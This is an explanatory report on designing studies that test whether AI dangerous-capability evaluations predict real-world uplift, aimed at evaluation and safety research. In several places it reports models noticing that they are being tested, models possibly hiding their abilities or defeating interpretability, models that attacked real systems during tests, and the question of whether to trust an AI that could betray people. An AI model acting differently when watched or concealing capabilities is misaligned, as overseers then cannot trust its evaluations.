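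A developer can apply different rules to different safeguards. Filters on a few dangerous topics impose a fairly small burden and are easy to reverse, so a small remaining chance of danger can justify them. Pausing development is a far greater burden. Planned Obsolescence argued that a model's success on the tests then available could not justify a pause, partly because governments should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Waiting for better evidence is dangerous, though, because a harmful model may arrive before anyone has a test convincing enough to justify stopping it. The blog therefore called for experts and decision-makers to agree in advance on tests demanding enough that a model's success would clearly justify a pause.

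## Choosing the next studies

Experts can agree on such tests only if they know what a high or low score predicts, and there is still little evidence on that. Five kinds of study would supply much of what is missing. Before starting each study, researchers should say which result would change what developers or regulators do.

Three research agendas include parts of this programme. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a May meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. Ziosi and colleagues list unresolved questions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals on capability evaluations, with an April 2025 deadline and expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million.

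### The same people and models on cheap and realistic tasks

The two biology studies of February 2026 cannot show whether a model that helps people more on a written test also helps them more in a laboratory, partly because they tested different people. A new study could randomly assign novices to one of four models or to the internet alone, then have everyone answer written questions and try to grow cells. Half of each group would do the laboratory work first, in case practice at one task helps with the other.

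Cell culture is a good choice because 55% of the internet group managed it in the earlier trial. Detecting a rise to 75% would take about 67 people in each of five groups, or 335 in all, more than twice as many as that trial had. Even then, the study would give only four data points for relating written uplift to laboratory uplift. If the two were unrelated, the four models would still rank in the same order on both one time in 24.

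The computer security version is cheaper because the model can work without a human user. Researchers could test ten models on a simulated network and then on a copy of a real organisation's network, while the organisation's security team tries to stop them. With ten models, the correlation between the two sets of results would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The main obstacle is that the security team will learn from each attack, so the models would have to attack in a random order.

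If the cheap task ranked the models correctly, developers could rely on it more between expensive trials. If models with very different written scores helped people equally in the laboratory, developers should stop treating a higher written score as a sign of greater danger.

### Trials that can exclude a stated level of uplift

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of success on its core tasks. To rule that out, a regulator or developer would first name the largest acceptable uplift, and researchers would then make the trial large enough to rule out anything greater.

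A trial needs far fewer people if more of them would succeed without a model. Suppose 6.6% succeed unaided, as in the laboratory trial, and the model makes no difference. A trial would then need about 364 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 95% confidence. If 20% succeed unaided, it would need about 103 per group. At the hours participants worked in the laboratory trial, the larger trial would take roughly 108,000 hours of laboratory work and the smaller one 30,000.

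Researchers could raise the starting rate by recruiting people with some laboratory experience. This would also fit SecureBio's concern about attackers who need only a little extra help. A developer would learn less about complete beginners, who need a separate trial with easier tasks.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) calls for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. If the whole interval around a study's uplift estimate fell below the threshold, a developer could justify lighter safeguards against that type of attacker, at least for models no stronger than the one tested. If the whole interval lay above the threshold, the developer would have rule-in evidence and could no longer describe its safeguards as a precaution.

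### Adding one realistic feature at a time

AISI's Zero Energy range differs from its earlier ranges in several ways, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters. Researchers could instead start with a simple range and add one feature at a time, such as active defenders, automatic protection on each machine, or users who make mistakes. They could also remove the model's initial access or the planted attack route.

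Testing five such changes separately takes six versions of the range, including the original. But some changes may matter only in combination. For example, defenders might be far more effective when the model has to break in from outside. The five changes can be combined in 32 ways. A standard statistical design uses 16 of these to estimate the effect of each change and each pair, assuming that combinations of three or more have no additional effect. With 20 attempts at each version, researchers could estimate the average effect of one change to within about 11 percentage points. Under the token limit AISI set for The Last Ones, those 320 attempts could use up to 32 billion tokens.

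A similar experiment in biology could help explain why models helped novices so much less in the laboratory. The model would have to:

1. find a mistake that researchers planted in a written protocol
2. diagnose a real failed experiment from complete records
3. diagnose it from the notes and photographs that a novice chooses to provide
4. guide the novice through a successful repeat

A sharp drop at the second step would suggest that the model cannot diagnose real failures. A drop at the third would suggest poor communication, and a drop at the fourth would suggest that the novice lacked manual skill or could not follow the instructions.

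Making a test more realistic can also change whether a model recognises it as a test, and researchers should measure this effect separately. Hobbhahn's *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* suggests telling a model to answer in one language if it thinks it is being evaluated and in another if it does not. Researchers would then compare its answers in tests with those in samples of real use.

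Building a convincing test may become very hard as tasks grow. *Open Problems*, a web page on the limits of evaluation, presents the conjecture that a consistent fake environment is harder to build than to detect, because the builder has to get every detail right and the model needs to find only one mistake. If each of 200 details had an independent 1% chance of revealing the test, the chance that none did would be 13%. The conjecture is unproven, and computer scientists know of artificial problems in which someone can plant a solution undetectably.

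The same page sketches an experiment that would measure the difficulty. An AI agent searches the web while software alters the pages to convince the agent that the date is a week later than it is. The easiest version fakes one software project's page, and the hardest fakes the whole internet. Some agents would do an unrelated task, while others would search for inconsistencies.

If active defenders cut a model's success rate from 90% to 10%, evaluators should stop citing results from undefended ranges as evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations. If no added feature changed the score much, they could keep using the simpler range.

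### Repeating the measurement across model generations

A relationship between test scores and uplift that holds for one generation of models may fail for the next. A platform trial, a design used in medical research, could help to check this. Researchers keep the trial running, adding new treatments as they become available and dropping old ones. An AI version would keep the tasks and grading fixed, recruit people continuously and add each important new model as a new group.

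Researchers should keep one old model in the trial throughout. People are getting better at using AI, and search engines now often show AI-written answers, so even the internet group will change. If success with the old model rose from 15% to 25%, researchers would know that something other than better models had raised it. The old model should be open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

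A study could test whether the relationship between proxy scores and uplift in two generations of models predicts uplift in the third. If it does, evaluators could hold trials less often; otherwise, regulators should treat a proxy's validation as expired whenever a new generation arrives. The obstacle is that someone would have to pay for a laboratory and staff for years without knowing which models will matter.

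### Predictions registered before release

Developers already make forecasts when they judge that a model is safe to release, but they rarely state them precisely enough for anyone to check. Before a release, a developer could give a government institute dated predictions of how likely specific events are over the next six months. For example, it could estimate the probability that outsiders will beat its reported cyber score by at least ten percentage points, or that investigators will confirm an attack in which the model did most of the work.

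Suppose a developer gives each of 20 events a 1% chance and two of them happen. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, two or more would happen less than 2% of the time, so the developer was probably overconfident. Epidemics are too rare for this method to check forecasts about them, and accurate forecasts of common events do not guarantee accurate forecasts of rare ones.

Ziosi and colleagues note that an international standard on risk assessment already emphasises comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. But the data on AI are poor. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely on voluntary participation, and their records are hard to combine. Developers also publish little about where people use their models, so ten incidents among a million users would look the same in a register as ten among 100 million.

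Information from real use can still reveal problems that tests missed. Bengio and colleagues give two examples in the Singapore Consensus. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch GPT-4o's excessive agreement with users. An analysis of a ChatGPT discussion forum also found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Neither example involved a catastrophic capability, but researchers could search for early signs of misuse in a similar way.

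If events that a developer called very unlikely keep happening, regulators should require a larger safety margin from it. A good forecasting record over several releases would give outsiders some reason to trust the developer's next forecast. Interpreting either result requires knowing which safeguards were on, because effective safeguards can keep incidents rare even when the model is dangerous.

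### Where the agendas overlap and what has begun

The table compares the five studies with the most closely related requests in each agenda.

| Study | Singapore Consensus | Ziosi and colleagues | Open Philanthropy's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and realistic tasks | Close the gap between benchmarks and real-world performance | Improve inferences about real-world effects | Learn when cheap results should trigger costly tests |
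| Trials that exclude a stated uplift | Pair uplift studies with thresholds | Integrate test results into models of risk | Run randomised trials with novices |
| One feature at a time | Reduce cues that reveal a test | Study complex settings with several agents | Build realistic test environments |
| Repeats across generations | Keep developing benchmarks that distinguish the best models | Keep tests valid and reproducible as models improve | Learn which improvements should trigger a retest |
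| Registered predictions | Share incident reports | Use data from deployment to review risk analyses | Offer bounties for beating the scores companies report |

The agendas differ in emphasis. Open Philanthropy wanted better science and harder benchmarks, preferably with tasks that take world-class experts days to complete. Ziosi and colleagues say who should work on each question and whether the problem is a lack of consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to apply what experts already agree on. They deliberately propose no solutions. The Singapore Consensus has the broadest scope and also covers how society can withstand misuse that isn't prevented.

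Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), has closed its call on capability evaluations. Its current programme, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, covers technical safety research, governance and capacity building (Research Connect, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*). Its call on AI governance closed in January 2026, and staff would spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. Researchers who want to run one of these studies may therefore have to approach the funder without a dedicated call.

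An earlier call, from November 2023, funded several benchmarks that evaluators have since used. Open Philanthropy cites LAB-Bench and Cybench, which the British and American government institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. But LAB-Bench had largely saturated by mid-2025, and Torchbearer Community, a group that campaigns on AI safety, reports that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench. A study that validated only one benchmark could become obsolete just as quickly, so researchers should include several, including some that are much too hard for current models.

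Large uplift trials are the furthest along of the five studies, since Active Site has run one and plans more. AISI has taken a step towards the paired computer security study by testing models on a staging copy of its own system. The fake-internet experiment is still only a sketch.

### Time, secrecy and access

The laboratory trial's results appeared six months after it ended, by which time developers had released stronger models. Late results can still inform decisions about open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the Singapore Consensus that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones, so by the time a trial's results appear, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable as the closed model in the trial.

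Publishing everything would be dangerous. If a report shows exactly where a model gave the most help, an attacker could learn which model to use and for what. Someone who wants to build a more dangerous model could also use a published test as a target. Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on both problems. Researchers can usually publish the design, the number of participants and the overall uplift, and handle the hazardous details as the STREAM standard suggests. To register predictions without revealing them yet, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that contains them. When the document later becomes public, anyone can use the hash to check that its wording has not changed.

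Outsiders often cannot run these studies without a developer's help, because the studies need versions of the model with safeguards off. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks, but deeper access could expose the developer's secrets. The Singapore Consensus describes a double-blind arrangement in which evaluators cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see which tests they run. Open Philanthropy asked about zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but said such methods would need significant breakthroughs.

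Even an evaluator with good access may not be independent. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. They describe proposed remedies, including pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Pooled funding seems especially suitable for a platform trial, because several developers would use the results and none of them should be able to stop the trial after a bad result.

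### Safer test environments

Evaluations can cause harm. In July 2026, models attacked real systems during tests. AISI and Anthropic have since restricted internet access in their tests and added live monitoring.

These changes make testing safer but also make the studies harder to design and interpret. Connecting a cyber range to the live internet is now especially hard to justify, though it is one of the most realistic features researchers could add. If convincing copies of the internet prove impossible to build, evaluators will have to accept less realistic tests of some abilities. The new controls also make it harder to compare scores from before and after the summer. A model tested in December may score lower than an older one did in June because it had fewer tools. Evaluators can check this by rerunning the older model in the new environment.

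Trials with people carry different risks, because eight weeks of practice could teach participants useful skills even if the tasks are harmless. Participants with prior experience might be closer to being able to misuse those skills. Researchers should therefore screen participants and split sensitive skills between groups where the design allows it. If they split the skills, they can't measure whether one person can complete the whole sequence, so they may sometimes have to choose the less informative trial.

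### Would better tests change any decisions?

Some critics think this programme would produce better measurements that nobody has to act on. In an essay summarised by Torchbearer Community, which he co-founded, Gabriel Alfour argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody must respond to it, and that no meaningful regulation would stop a model because of a test result. The group adds that METR's chief executive has said its work so far has not provided meaningful oversight.

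This is a good argument for binding rules, but tests do have some effect. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 partly because tests could not rule out danger, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber after rating it Critical. Both decisions were voluntary, so a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently. Better studies would not solve that problem, but a regulator would need them to write a defensible rule.

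Game theory suggests that tests could make such rules cheaper to enforce. *Open Problems* describes a simple game in which a person decides whether to trust an AI that could gain by betraying them. Without a test, the person must be able to commit to a penalty that outweighs the AI's gain, but if a test can predict the AI's behaviour, they only have to commit to paying for the test, which might cost $100 instead of $100,000. The researchers have not managed to extend the result beyond this game, and the result assumes that the AI behaves the same way inside and outside the test.

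Alfour's second argument is that external AI evaluations can put the burden of proof on outsiders, who must show that a model is dangerous. A drug company, by contrast, must show that its product is safe before selling it. Evaluators also depend on developers for access and must often accept their terms.

He is right about the danger, but it comes from who bears the burden of proof, and the same studies could be used whoever bears it. If a regulator required a developer to exclude a stated level of uplift before lifting its safeguards, the developer would have to pay for a large enough trial, and an inconclusive result would count against it. Drug regulation relies on trials for the same reason. A stricter rule that barred any release until a trial had finished would delay every model by months. That may be reasonable for models near a dangerous threshold, but it would be hard to justify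 for all models.

### Would evidence from model internals be better?

A deeper objection is that observing behaviour cannot establish what a very capable model can do. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues accept that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They cite Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which found that Claude 4.6 expressed awareness of being tested so often that the test results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Adding realistic features may reduce this problem, but if the conjecture about fake environments is right, the problem will get worse as models improve.

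Evaluators can still make a limited claim about misuse by a specified attacker. The objection is much harder to answer for a model that might hide its abilities and act on its own, and evaluators should not claim that such a model is safe based on behavioural tests alone.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal states, could help because a model that controls its answers may not control those states as well. Some people think the money should go to this research, but the existing methods are not reliable enough to replace tests. For example, Le and colleagues' method of editing internal states failed on a circuit-broken model. *Open Problems* also lists interpretability among the methods that a strategic AI might learn to defeat.

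The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Researchers who train a probe, a tool that reads a particular signal from a model's internal state, need examples of the behaviour it should detect. Hobbhahn's list recommends designing deception tests that can supply matched examples for training probes. Even a perfect reading of a model's internals would not show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

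Researchers could compare internal measures with test scores directly at little extra cost. In the study with both written and laboratory tasks, they could use open-weight models and record an internal measure of each model's biological ability alongside its test score. After enough rounds, they could check which better predicts laboratory uplift for models left out of the analysis. If the internal measure did, funders would have a strong reason to move money towards that approach.
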